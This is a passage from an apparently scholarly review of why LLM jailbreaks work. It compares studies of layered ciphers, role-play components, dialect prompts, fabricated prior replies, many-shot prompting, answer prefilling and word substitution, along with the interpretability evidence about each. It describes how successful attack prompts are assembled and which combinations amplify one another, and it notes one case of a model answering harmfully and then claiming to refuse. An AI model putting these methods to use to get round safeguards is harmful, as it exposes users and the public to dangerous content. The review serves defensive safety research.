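| Model | Neither cipher | Word substitution | Second cipher | Both | Interaction |
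|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | 40% | 78% | −2 points |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 8% | 66% | 66% | 24% | −100 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 54% | 32% | 46% | +8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 88% | 32% | 46% | −8 points |

The rise from 40% to 78% on GPT-4o is a large benefit of layering, as the paper says, but it almost exactly equals the sum of the two separate gains. With 50 requests per condition, the margin of error is about 22 points either way, so moderate amplification or interference remains possible. On Gemini-1.5-Flash the layers interfered with each other, probably because the model could rarely decode the result. A second disguise can make a request harder to answer as well as harder to recognise as harmful, so there is no general reason to expect disguises to amplify one another.

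### Eight combinations of persona, scenario and instructions

The best evidence for amplification comes from role play. Chowdhury and colleagues divided role-play prompts into three parts: a persona that gave the model an identity and an assignment, a scenario that presented the request as part of a situation, and closing instructions after the request that set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They ran all eight combinations, from the bare request to the full role play. They kept the request, the chat format, the policy on system messages, and the wording and order of the parts the same throughout.

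The experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, all open-weight models. It used 257 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic and in the same form. The role play had four settings, including a military briefing and a historical case study. Each model always picked its most probable next token, so no attack could succeed through repeated sampling. With eight combinations, four settings and four models, the 457 harmful requests produced 58,496 replies. An automated judge sorted these into refusals, harmful compliance and other replies, such as safe discussion or fragments with too little content to help.

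The published breakdown of all eight combinations averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
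| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The three parts separately raised harmful compliance by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 points, a total of under 22, but together they raised it by 66. If each part had been tested only on its own, persona and scenario would have seemed to have little effect.

Without the persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points (95% interval 36.8 to 40.1), and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points (51.9 to 55.4). The interaction between scenario and instructions, calculated for all four models, was +35.0 points (32.9 to 37.0). Subtracting the interaction from each gain gives the effect on a bare request: the scenario would add only about 3 points, and the instructions about 19.

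The scenario and the closing instructions amplify each other even when their effects are measured in odds instead of percentage points. In the three-model averages, multiplying their separate effects on the odds of harmful compliance predicts a combined rate of about 35%, but the actual rate was 66%. This check is rough because it averages over models and settings, but the gap is wide. Refusals follow the same pattern. The scenario alone reduced them by 14 points, the instructions alone by 13, and the two together by 54. The instructions therefore also made models less likely to refuse, besides drawing fuller answers from models that had already agreed to help.

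Combining the scenario with a persona or with instructions produced almost the same share of refusals, 23.6% and 23.7% respectively. But 50.5% of replies were harmful with the persona, compared with 65.8% with the instructions. The other 25.8% and 10.5% were neither refusals nor harmful. An experiment that counted every non-refusal as a success would have rated the two combinations as about equally effective.

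With the persona present, the interaction between scenario and instructions disappeared or reversed. Across the four models it was −9.2 points, with an interval from −11.4 to −6.9. In the three-model table, every pair of parts has a positive interaction when the third part is absent and a negative one when it is present. The interaction drops from 34 points to about −4 for scenario and instructions, from 27 to about −10 for persona and scenario, and from 21 to about −17 for persona and instructions.

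A threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose that for many requests no single part is enough to get a harmful answer, but any two are. Adding a second part would then have a large effect and adding a third a smaller one, because few requests would still lack a harmful answer. On Qwen3, the full role play got harmful answers to 97.3% of the AdvBench requests, so the 100% ceiling may also have limited the later gains. A threshold is compatible with several explanations of jailbreaks, including lowered suspicion and a broken link, and the behavioural results alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

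Uncertain labels are a bigger concern than sampling error. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, and 86% of those were labeled harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the results could move if every uncertain label and every "other" label were wrong in the most damaging direction. The gain from adding the scenario to the instructions could fall from 38.4 points to 9.9, and the gain from adding the instructions to the scenario could fall from 53.7 to 17.9, so both would stay positive. The interaction without the persona could fall from +35.0 to −10.2, and the interaction with the persona could lie anywhere between −76.3 and +53.5.

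These worst cases would require the judge's errors to line up with the experimental conditions, which random errors would not do but a systematic error might. For example, the closing instructions changed the form of the answer, and a judge could wrongly rate a reply as useful because it was well organised. No independent human check of a representative sample has ruled this out. The large interaction without the persona is still more likely than not to be real, especially because it also appears in refusals, which are easier to recognise. The smaller negative interaction with the persona is much less certain.

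The design is still better suited to detecting amplification than either experiment by Handa's team. It measures the rate for each part alone, keeps the wording of each part fixed, and uses several hundred requests on each of four models. It also includes the kind of combination that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt left out of their test of Claude v1.3.

This study does not test word substitution, because the harmful request stayed in plain words throughout. Persona and scenario are forms of framing. The closing instructions are only loosely comparable to the priming sentence in the substitution experiments. Both come after the request and encourage an answer, but the instructions also combine a task, rules and an output format. The results show that framing and instructions can amplify each other. They do not establish whether either would amplify the effect of word substitution, which may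 hide the harm from the model, while role play leaves it visible.

A simple extension of the same method could answer that question. For each request, an experimenter would choose the replaced words and the priming sentence in advance, then test the plain request, each change alone, and both together. The conditions without substitution would need an equivalent decoding task, and those without priming would need a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Otherwise, a gain might come from decoding or from a longer prompt.

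### Dialect, combined techniques and prompt length

One study got past models' safeguards with requests in classical Chinese, using an optimiser that tried different ways of constructing the prompt and kept those that worked best. It was unclear whether the unusual language or the way the prompts were constructed was responsible. To separate the two, *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, May 2026) compared classical Chinese, Shanghainese and Cantonese on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. It tested 50 AdvBench requests under each of six conditions for every combination of language and model, a total of 1,800 evaluations.

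Three conditions used no optimiser and presented the request in English, in Mandarin or in a direct translation into the dialect. Their success rates were between 0% and 8%. In the other three, the optimiser could use strategies such as roles, metaphors and settings, and success rates were between 98% and 100%, whether the final prompt was in dialect or in Mandarin. In a further test with culturally neutral strategies instead of culturally specific ones, all conditions reached 100%, including those in English.

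Dialect was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a high success rate. This is evidence against a simple form of the uncovered-wordings explanation, in which any wording rare in safety training gets past refusal. However, the model may have learned to connect a dialect's words with harm, and those words keep their ordinary meanings, so the result doesn't carry over directly to substitution, where a word stands for something other than its ordinary meaning.

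Repeated attempts explain little of the difference between the two groups. The optimiser could make up to 25 attempts at a request, whereas the other conditions had one. But if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed only about 40% of the time. With the culturally neutral strategies, the average number of attempts was between 1.24 and 1.54, so the first prompt usually worked. A control that sampled from the strategies without learning from earlier results succeeded on all 33 requests tested so far. How the prompt is constructed appears to matter more than the search, although the control is unfinished.

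The measured effect of prompt construction depends on the scoring. Xu counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 80 points, which could include a 20-point bonus from a keyword check. Under this rule, the success rate with optimisation was 100% with the original judge and 88.8% with a second judge, Qwen-Max. In a sample of 303 replies, half of them to optimised prompts, the original judge's rating reached 80 without the bonus for only about 5% of replies, compared with about 45% for Qwen-Max. Prompt construction still made a large difference when Qwen-Max judged the replies, but the near-perfect rates are partly a result of the scoring rule.

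The high rates also make it impossible to tell whether dialect amplifies the other strategies, because it cannot improve on any strategy that already reaches 100% in Mandarin. The number of attempts is more informative. With the full method on GPT-4o, classical Chinese needed 2.56 attempts on average, Shanghainese 3.54 and Cantonese 5.14. All three took more attempts than the culturally neutral strategies did in any language. Dialect and its cultural setting therefore showed no sign of making the attack easier, though the two sets of strategies also differed in other ways.

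Xu classified the techniques in the successful Shanghainese and Cantonese prompts to find out what they had in common. Few relied on a single technique. A typical prompt set a culturally specific scene, referred to the harmful subject through a harmless object, explained what the expression stood for, and gave the answer a set structure. Such a prompt combines framing with something close to the stated form of substitution. In a sample of 20 optimised prompts, all explained their disguised expressions and set a structure for the answer, while each of these features appeared only once in a sample of 20 prompts without optimisation.

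This shows which techniques the optimiser selected, but not that they amplify one another. It may have combined techniques because each added a little, because they had a greater effect together than the total of their separate effects, or because the available strategies made such combinations likely. Removing one technique at a time from a successful prompt would help to distinguish these possibilities. Xu did not do this, and warns against treating any of the techniques as necessary or sufficient.

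Among the successful prompts in each dialect, length had almost no correlation with the number of attempts needed. This is weak evidence against a simpler explanation, that prompts combining techniques work because they tend to be long and extra text weakens refusal regardless of its content. The evidence is weak because the comparison includes only successes, and because all of those prompts already contained much more than the bare request. Neither Xu nor Chowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by adding neutral text of varying length to the same requests.

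## Earlier turns, repeated examples and answer openings

Role play, priming sentences and word substitution all change the user's message. A chat model's output also depends on the earlier conversation and on the first words of its own reply. An attacker who controls this text can leave the request almost unchanged. An attacker can also change only the stated reason for asking, or divide a task into smaller requests. These methods differ in how much of the harm they leave visible, so they help in comparing the five explanations.

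### A fabricated earlier reply

Response Attack adds a fabricated earlier reply to the conversation. Miao and colleagues based it on the premise that safety training guards against harmful requests but often overlooks unsafe content already in the conversation. They removed parts of the attack and measured how often it still succeeded, using HarmBench requests on eight models from 2024 and 2025. This does not test the premise directly, which would require presenting the same content once as a request and once as an earlier reply. The table gives success rates for one attempt per request.

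| Condition | Average of eight models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reframed request alone | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Plain request, full fabricated reply | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Plain request, fabricated outline | 29.9% | 4.5% |
| Reframed request, full fabricated reply | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| Reframed request, fabricated outline | 73.3% | 71.0% |

The paper's headline rate of 94.8% is not comparable with these figures, because it allows up to three attempts per request.

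The experiment did not test the plain request alone, so the interaction between reframing and the fabricated reply is unknown. But it has a lower limit because a success rate can't be negative. If A₀ is the plain request's success rate on GPT-4.1, in percent, the interaction with the full reply is 78.5 − 51.0 − 20.0 + A₀, or at least 7.5 percentage points. With the outline, it is at least 15.5 points. Across all eight models, the full reply and the reframing amplify each other only if plain requests succeed more than about 27% of the time. On QwQ-32B, the full reply with a plain request already reached 79%, so reframing could add little.

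Among the eight models, GPT-4.1 provides the strongest case for amplification, but its margins of error are wide. The rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 requests per condition and an error of roughly 10 points either way on the interaction.

Reframing the request also changed the fabricated reply, because a separate model wrote that reply to whichever version of the request it received. To test whether this mattered, Miao and colleagues left out the user's opening question. Replies written for reframed requests then led to harmful answers 75.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for replies written for plain requests. The reframing therefore works partly by making the fabricated reply milder.

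Replacing the fabricated reply with a sentence that merely agreed to help reduced the success rate to 40.5%, lower than for the reframed request alone, so agreement in an earlier turn is evidently not enough to raise it. Putting the whole exchange into a single user message, with no speaker labels, still gave 74.8%, so the attack can work without the model taking the harmful text for its own earlier words. Its success seems to depend mostly on the content of that text.

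Lowered suspicion explains this result poorly, since harmful material in a conversation should make a model more likely to refuse, although it could explain why milder replies work better. Competing objectives are a better explanation, because a model learns to continue a conversation coherently as well as to refuse. Uncovered wordings are also a plausible explanation if safety training consists mainly of isolated requests. Training a model to refuse in conversations of this kind, then testing it on different kinds of harmful context, would help distinguish the last two explanations.

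### Many examples and a power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with fabricated exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all adopt the harmful behaviour on a test of malevolent personality traits.

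The effect grew in a regular way. With n examples in the prompt, the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply followed

L(n) = C n^(−α) + K,

where a lower L means a more probable reply. This is a power law, shifted by the constant K.

To illustrate the formula with a harmless habit, suppose the examples show an assistant ending every answer with the name of a fruit, and let C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. Assume also that the habit is equally likely after every question. With one example, L is 4, so the model names a fruit with probability e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves L, so with 16 examples L is 1 and the probability is 37%. The probability rises to 61% with 64 examples and 78% with 256.

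Each of the three constants matters for defence in a different way. Doubling C to 8 would raise the number of examples needed to reach 37% from 16 to 64, which would delay the habit but not prevent it. If α were reduced to zero, extra examples would have no effect. A K of 0.5 would cap the probability at 61%, however long the prompt. When K is zero, a plot of log L against log n is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α.

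Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. They take this as evidence that the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger values of α, so they learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples.

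The study also shows that prompt length alone can't explain why refusal weakens. When the final request concerned deception, examples of only discrimination failed, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The model seems to have learned a general habit of answering harmful requests, but only when the examples were varied.

Adding an instruction that creates competing objectives made harmful replies more likely at every number of examples tested. Adding an optimised string of characters had a large effect with no examples but a much smaller one in long prompts. As with layered ciphers, combining two effective attacks does not necessarily work better than using one alone.

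### What training changed

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept, C, but left α almost unchanged. Training on many-shot prompts with harmless replies had the same effect. Those training prompts had up to 10 examples, while the test prompts for supervised fine-tuning had up to 30. After either kind of training, an attacker would need more examples but could still succeed.

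Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on about 4,000 conversations, some of which ended with the model refusing after a long run of harmful examples. The slope became much flatter, and on three of four datasets it disappeared or reversed. Over-refusal also fell. Their result was probably better because their training prompts contained 8 to 49 harmful examples, nearly the whole range they tested, whereas the earlier tests went well beyond the training range. On the dataset where some slope remained, they estimated that failures would begin at about 256 examples. Testing this would take four times as much text as they could fit in the prompt, so nobody has checked it.

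This is roughly what the uncovered-wordings explanation predicts, if a very long run of examples counts as a kind of prompt that safety training can cover or miss. The competing-objectives explanation is compatible with it and accounts for why the examples influence the model at all.

A warning can also counter the examples without any training. Anil and colleagues placed cautionary text before and after a prompt with 205 examples, which cut the attack success rate on deception requests from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals at the beginning cut it only to 54%. The model could probably still recognise harm despite the harmful examples, since a short warning restored refusal. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured the warning's effect on ordinary use. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes defending with one fixed safety example, on the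 theory that harmful examples shift a model much as fine-tuning does.

The power law is less reliable on newer models. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that adding examples did not consistently raise the success rate on open-source models, and suggests that safety training aimed at a particular number of examples could explain this. When Miao and colleagues ran the many-shot attack to compare it with their own, it succeeded 6.7% of the time on average and never on GPT-4.1 or Gemini-2.5-Flash. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because a team has little reason to optimize a rival attack, and the two Llama 3 models had room for only 16 examples.

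### The first words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the success of supplied answer openings, which Vega and colleagues had observed in 2023, to what safety training changes. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token. Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The full reply now has a probability of 0.09%, and the model looks safe. But if an attacker supplies h₁, the rest follows 90% of the time.

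To see whether real models had this weakness, the team compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p and q are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to each possible next token v. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. With only two possible tokens, it would be about 0.37 if the trained model gave them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the base model gave each 50%. In both pairs of models, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

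Base models gave far fewer harmful replies when a refusal opening was supplied. Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests with no supplied opening, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when its reply already began with one of five standard refusal phrases. A model that has only learned to open with a refusal can therefore look almost as safe as one with much deeper training.

Qi and colleagues suggest why training stops there. People who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

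The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to switch to a refusal even after a harmful answer had begun. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests, and half the time they started the response with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions, which helped preserve the model's usefulness.

| Harmful tokens already in place | Original model | After recovery training |
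|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also reduced the success rate of an attack that used an optimised suffix, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, so its benefit extended beyond one kind of input. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The weakness persists in newer models than those in that experiment. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested more than 20 ways of supplying the opening of a model's answer and found that such attacks worked on all the major open-weight models of the time. Some reasoning models partly resisted generic openings but not ones tailored to them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an explicit safety assessment before its reply. The safety decision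 still comes near the start of the output, but safety no longer depends on a fragile opening phrase.

The broken-link explanation fits answer openings well. The harmful request is in full view, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a harm signal remains readable deep into a harmful answer. The experimenters inserted special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer, and the signal was much clearer at those tokens than at the last token of the answer itself. The uncovered-wordings explanation gives a cause for the broken link, which is that training rarely includes replies that begin badly. Lowered suspicion and late meaning explain little here, because an opening has no bearing on the asker's purpose and disguises no words.

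However, shallow training can't fully explain why priming sentences, fabricated earlier replies and many-shot prompts work. In those attacks the model still writes its own first words and could open with a refusal, so the added context must first make a refusal less likely. Shallow training then explains why little stops the answer once it has begun. It may also explain why a sentence of agreement worked poorly in an earlier turn but answer openings work well in the current one, because after an earlier turn the model begins a new reply and can still refuse.

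### Stated reasons and divided tasks

The 48.5% rate for reframed requests is some evidence that an apparently legitimate reason can work without other context. The rate ranged from 34% on Llama-3-8B to 68% on QwQ-32B. But an auxiliary model reworded each request as well as choosing a reason to suit it, and there was no plain baseline for measuring how much either change added. In the role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, a scenario alone raised harmful compliance by only about 5 points. Lowered suspicion and competing objectives both remain possible explanations.

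Dividing a task into smaller questions changes what the model has to judge. Someone could get a cake recipe by asking about flour, then eggs, then oven temperatures, without ever mentioning cake. Each question is ordinary, and only the combination reveals the aim. If the task is harmful, each step might show little sign of harm, as the lowered-suspicion explanation predicts, and a model trained on complete requests might never have learned to judge the parts together.

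Miao and colleagues included two attacks of this type as baselines. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from a harmless start, succeeded 61.3% of the time on the three models for which results were reported. ActorAttack averaged 82.8% across all eight models, but it adapts to the model's replies and can use three separate conversations of up to five turns for each request. Both rates combine the effect of dividing the request with those of persistence, adaptation and earlier replies. Miao and colleagues add that such attacks can drift from the original aim. A cleaner test would ask a model the same fixed questions in one conversation and in separate ones.

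### How the changes compare

| Change | What the model can still see | Do the harmful words remain? | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming sentence | The whole request | Yes | Competing objectives |
| Word substitution | The form of the request and clues to its meaning | Only in a key, if there is one | Uncovered wordings or late meaning |
| Fabricated earlier reply | The topic, and harmful content in the reply | Usually | Competing objectives or uncovered wordings |
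| Many examples | The whole request and every example | Yes | Competing objectives, with gaps in training |
| Answer opening | The whole request | Yes | Broken link, with gaps in training |
| Stated reason | The task, with a new purpose | Usually | Lowered suspicion or competing objectives |
| Divided task | The parts, but perhaps not the aim | Often not | Lowered suspicion or uncovered wordings |

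The categories overlap. A many-shot prompt is a fabricated conversation repeated many times. When a task is divided across turns, the model's earlier replies are genuine, but they can influence its next reply just as fabricated ones do. When the fabricated reply in Response Attack is an outline, the follow-up asks only for the missing detail, so the attack also divides the task.

In the inferred form of word substitution, the model learns what a word stands for from several sentences in the prompt. Adding more of these sentences led to more refusals on Gemma-3-27B, whereas many-shot jailbreaks tend to become more effective with more examples. Learning a word's hidden meaning may therefore affect refusal differently from learning a habit of compliance, even though both depend on examples.

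## How a harmless word takes on another meaning inside the model

A language model can learn a new meaning for an ordinary word within a single prompt. Yona and colleagues (*In-Context Representation Hijacking*, December 2025) gave ChatGPT fifteen sentences about baking, icing and slicing a zebra. When they asked how to make a zebra, it replied with a cake recipe. Llama-3.1-8B followed two replacements at once. After a few sentences that used "sleep" for "bake" and "truck" for "cake", it explained how to sleep a truck, with advice about dough and a preheated oven.

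### How context changes a hidden state

The starting numbers for "zebra" are the same in a prompt about a zoo as in one about a kitchen, and each layer adds to them. In simplified form, the hidden state h of token i changes from layer ℓ to the next by

hᵢ(ℓ + 1) = hᵢ(ℓ) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ(ℓ) + F,

where j runs over token i and the tokens before it. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and set how much token i takes from each token j. The matrix V, learned in training, determines what it takes, and F is a further calculation on the token's own numbers. For the last "zebra" in the baking prompt, the sum can bring in information from "oven" and "frosting", and from earlier uses of "zebra" that have already absorbed their own sentences.

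Suppose one number in the hidden state for "zebra" measures how strongly the word means an animal, and another measures how strongly it means cake. The state starts at (4, 0), and each layer adds (−0.5, 1). It is (3, 2) after two layers and (2, 4) after four, so the word changes from mostly animal to mostly cake but keeps some of its first meaning. In a real model, a meaning is spread over many numbers and the changes are much less regular.

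ChatGPT's recipe alternated two colours of batter to make stripes, so "zebra" may have kept some of its ordinary meaning while standing for cake. But striped zebra cakes exist, and the model may just have produced a recipe for one.

The choice of substitute word seems to matter little. When Yona and colleagues tried five nouns, five pronouns, five adjectives and five verbs as substitutes in harmful requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) for each group was between 52% and 56%. This suggests that the surrounding sentences supply the new meaning, whichever word is used.

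### The logit lens

The logit lens shows which word a hidden state would produce if the model stopped computing at a given layer. It takes the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into vocabulary scores and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If "cake" scored highest for the last "zebra" at layer 25, that would suggest the new meaning had formed by then.

Training fits this matrix to the final layer, so readings from earlier layers are often gibberish. The model uses the final state at each position to predict the next token, so a late reading at "zebra" may show that prediction instead of the word's meaning.

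Yona and colleagues applied the lens to one harmful prompt on Llama-3-70B. The harmful word that had been replaced became the top reading at the substitute's position from about layer 55, and at the grammatical article just before it from about layer 40. The earlier sentences probably led the model to expect the harmful word after the article. Yona and colleagues instead describe the reading at the article as a small spillover from the substitute, but the substitute comes later in the prompt, so it can't affect the article's hidden state.

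The lens showed no trace of the replaced word in any layer of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Failing to find a meaning with this tool is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. For the last "zebra" in the baking prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and save the word's hidden state at one layer.
2. Prepare a second prompt containing a list in which every item is followed by a copy of itself, with a placeholder as the last item.
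3. Replace the placeholder's starting numbers with the saved hidden state.
4. Let the model continue the list. Since the pattern calls for a copy, the next word should name whatever the saved state represents.

The second prompt contains none of the baking sentences, so if the model continues with "cake", the information must have come from the saved state. Repeating this test for every layer gives a reading of the word's meaning at each one.

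These readings can also mislead. In early layers they mostly reflect the token itself, and in later layers they increasingly reflect the next token. The second prompt makes some words more likely regardless of what the saved state contains, and the best interpretation is often among the ten most probable words but not the most probable. Yona and colleagues therefore compared runs with and without the saved state inserted, and measured how much it changed the probabilities of the substitute and the word it replaced. Because they measured only those two words, this method can't detect a third meaning.

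*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that, for some tasks, descriptions from tools of this kind contained only what the describing model could have worked out from the original input text. A reading of "cake" might likewise show only that the hidden state carries information about the baking sentences, not that the model treats "zebra" as meaning cake when it writes its answer.

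### What the readings showed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

For their main measurement, Yona and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They averaged the readings over 29 harmful requests, each preceded by ten sentences containing the substitute word. In the early layers, the readings showed the word's ordinary meaning. The signal for that meaning weakened in later layers, while the signal for the replaced concept rose from a low level and overtook it. The ordinary meaning was still dominant at layer 12, where intervening on a single refusal direction has the most effect.

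The result is more convincing for the later layers than for the early ones. The replaced word appeared in neither prompt, so its rise in the later layers must reflect something the model inferred from context. In early layers, Patchscopes tends to return the token itself, which here was the substitute. It could therefore show the ordinary meaning at layer 12 even if the harmful meaning had already begun to affect other parts of the computation.

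The 29 requests also lack a comparison group, since the team chose only requests where the substitution had prevented a refusal. If disguised requests that the model refused showed the same shift at the same layers, the timing of the shift would not explain why these 29 succeeded.

### Did the meaning arrive too late?

Yona and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis the idea that the new meaning appears too late to trigger a refusal. They also suggest that a mixture of meanings may fall short of what triggers one. In the numerical example above, the value for cake is 2 at layer 2 and 4 at layer 4. If refusal required a value of 3, a check at layer 2 would miss the cake and a check at layer 4 would catch it. If refusal required 5, both checks would miss it, so their timing wouldn't matter.

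To separate the hypotheses, an experimenter would have to change the word's meaning at a chosen layer and see whether the refusal returned. For example, a model might refuse to give cake recipes but answer when "zebra" replaces "cake". The experimenter runs the plain request, saves the hidden states of "cake", and copies them over those of "zebra" in the disguised request. Both hypotheses predict that copying them into the early layers will restore the refusal. Their predictions differ when the states are copied only into layers after the one where refusal forms. The mixed-meaning hypothesis predicts a refusal, because the cake meaning is at full strength, while the late-meaning hypothesis predicts that the model will still answer. If neither change restored the refusal, a broken link between recognising cake and refusing would be more likely. The experimenter should also copy in the states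 of an unrelated word, to check whether any disturbance causes a refusal.

A simpler test would repeat the Patchscopes measurement on Gemma-3-27B with different numbers of context sentences, to see whether the harmful meaning forms earlier as refusals increase. The published measurements all used ten context sentences and a different model.

None of the 2026 studies discussed here ran the copying test on substituted words. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) comes closest in subject. Its team tried to determine whether encoded prompts damage the model's representation of harm or leave it intact but unused. Damage would call for more or better safety data, while an unused representation would call for a repair to how the model uses it. The team withdrew the attempt because its probe did not transfer reliably to encoded text, and concluded that refusal rates alone can't show which explanation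 is correct.

The explanation that a substituted word takes on its harmful meaning too late to trigger refusal assumes that refusal depends on early layers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compared 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and found that the harmful word had a strong causal effect on refusal from the shallow and intermediate layers onwards. This is consistent with the assumption, but the prompts were plain requests, in which the word has its harmful meaning from the start. The result therefore doesn't show that a harmful meaning formed in later layers would fail to trigger refusal.

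Three results are evidence against the idea that a model checks for harm only in its early layers. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass a prompt through the same layers several times. One of them, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refused 98% of harmful prompts at full depth but only 32% after a single pass. In *SafeDepth*, running one later layer that the model would otherwise have skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. This made the refusal token more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by layer 18. Applying the same direction throughout the generation of the reply did produce refusals.

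Refusal may therefore depend on later layers and on the reply as it develops. Every token the model writes re-enters the network at the first layer, so once a reply about zebras mentions flour, eggs and a cake tin, a check in the early layers could detect the real subject. The word's late change in meaning could explain why the model starts to answer, but it doesn't explain why the model continues. The shallow safety training described by Qi and colleagues could plausibly explain that. In one example from Yona and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a harmful answer and then ended it by saying that it would not help.

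Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless prompts that models wrongly refused and replaced one harm-associated word in each with a harmless synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2. Refusal evidently depends partly on the word itself. Substitution removes that word, so it could reduce refusals no matter how early the model worked out the new meaning. The size of these drops suggests that, for most models, this explains only part of the effect.

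### Decoding success and attack success

Word substitution fails as an attack if the model doesn't infer the intended meaning, so Yona and colleagues sorted replies into harmful answers, refusals and literal misunderstandings, such as a lesson on washing and storing vegetables.

In the final version of their paper, Handa and colleagues measured decoding separately, as the share of disguised requests that a model reconstructed correctly. The table lists this share next to the ASR for word substitution with a stated key. The prompts probably also contained priming sentences.

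| Model | Requests decoded | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 40% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 92% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 88% |

GPT-4o decoded the most requests but gave the fewest harmful answers, while Llama-3.1-8B decoded slightly fewer and answered nearly all of them. Every model decoded requests easily with a key in the prompt, so differences in attack success mostly reflect what the models did after decoding. Handa and colleagues also observe that when two models decode about equally well, the larger one tends to be safer.

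Their claim that more capable models are more exposed is based on results with harder disguises. Only GPT-4o could consistently decode two layered ciphers, and layering nearly doubled its ASR. Decoding can't explain that rise, since GPT-4o decoded 98% of requests with word substitution alone, 94% with the second cipher alone and 92% with both. Adding the second cipher made refusal much less likely while leaving the meaning almost as recoverable. This fits both the late-meaning explanation, if a harder disguise takes more model layers to resolve, and the uncovered-wordings explanation.

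The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. On the same layered prompts, Llama-3.1-8B decoded none of the requests, yet the judge marked 46% of its replies as unsafe. Handa and colleagues read some replies and found that models can infer a request from a partly reconstructed sentence. The priming sentences may also have given away the subject, or the judge may have flagged replies that were unsafe but answered a different question. "Decoded" here means that the model reconstructed the request correctly, and a model can understand a request without doing so.

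A separate test supports this. Handa and colleagues used ten ciphers to encode harmless English sentences and strings of random characters. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash decoded the random strings less often than the sentences, by an average of 22.75%. The models were apparently guessing likely words as well as following the decoding rule, which is easier when a sentence makes sense.

### Are stronger models more exposed?

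The attack success rate is roughly A = D × C, where D is the share of disguised requests the model understands and C is the share of those it answers harmfully. Greater capability raises D, but it may lower C if the model also gets better at recognising disguised harm.

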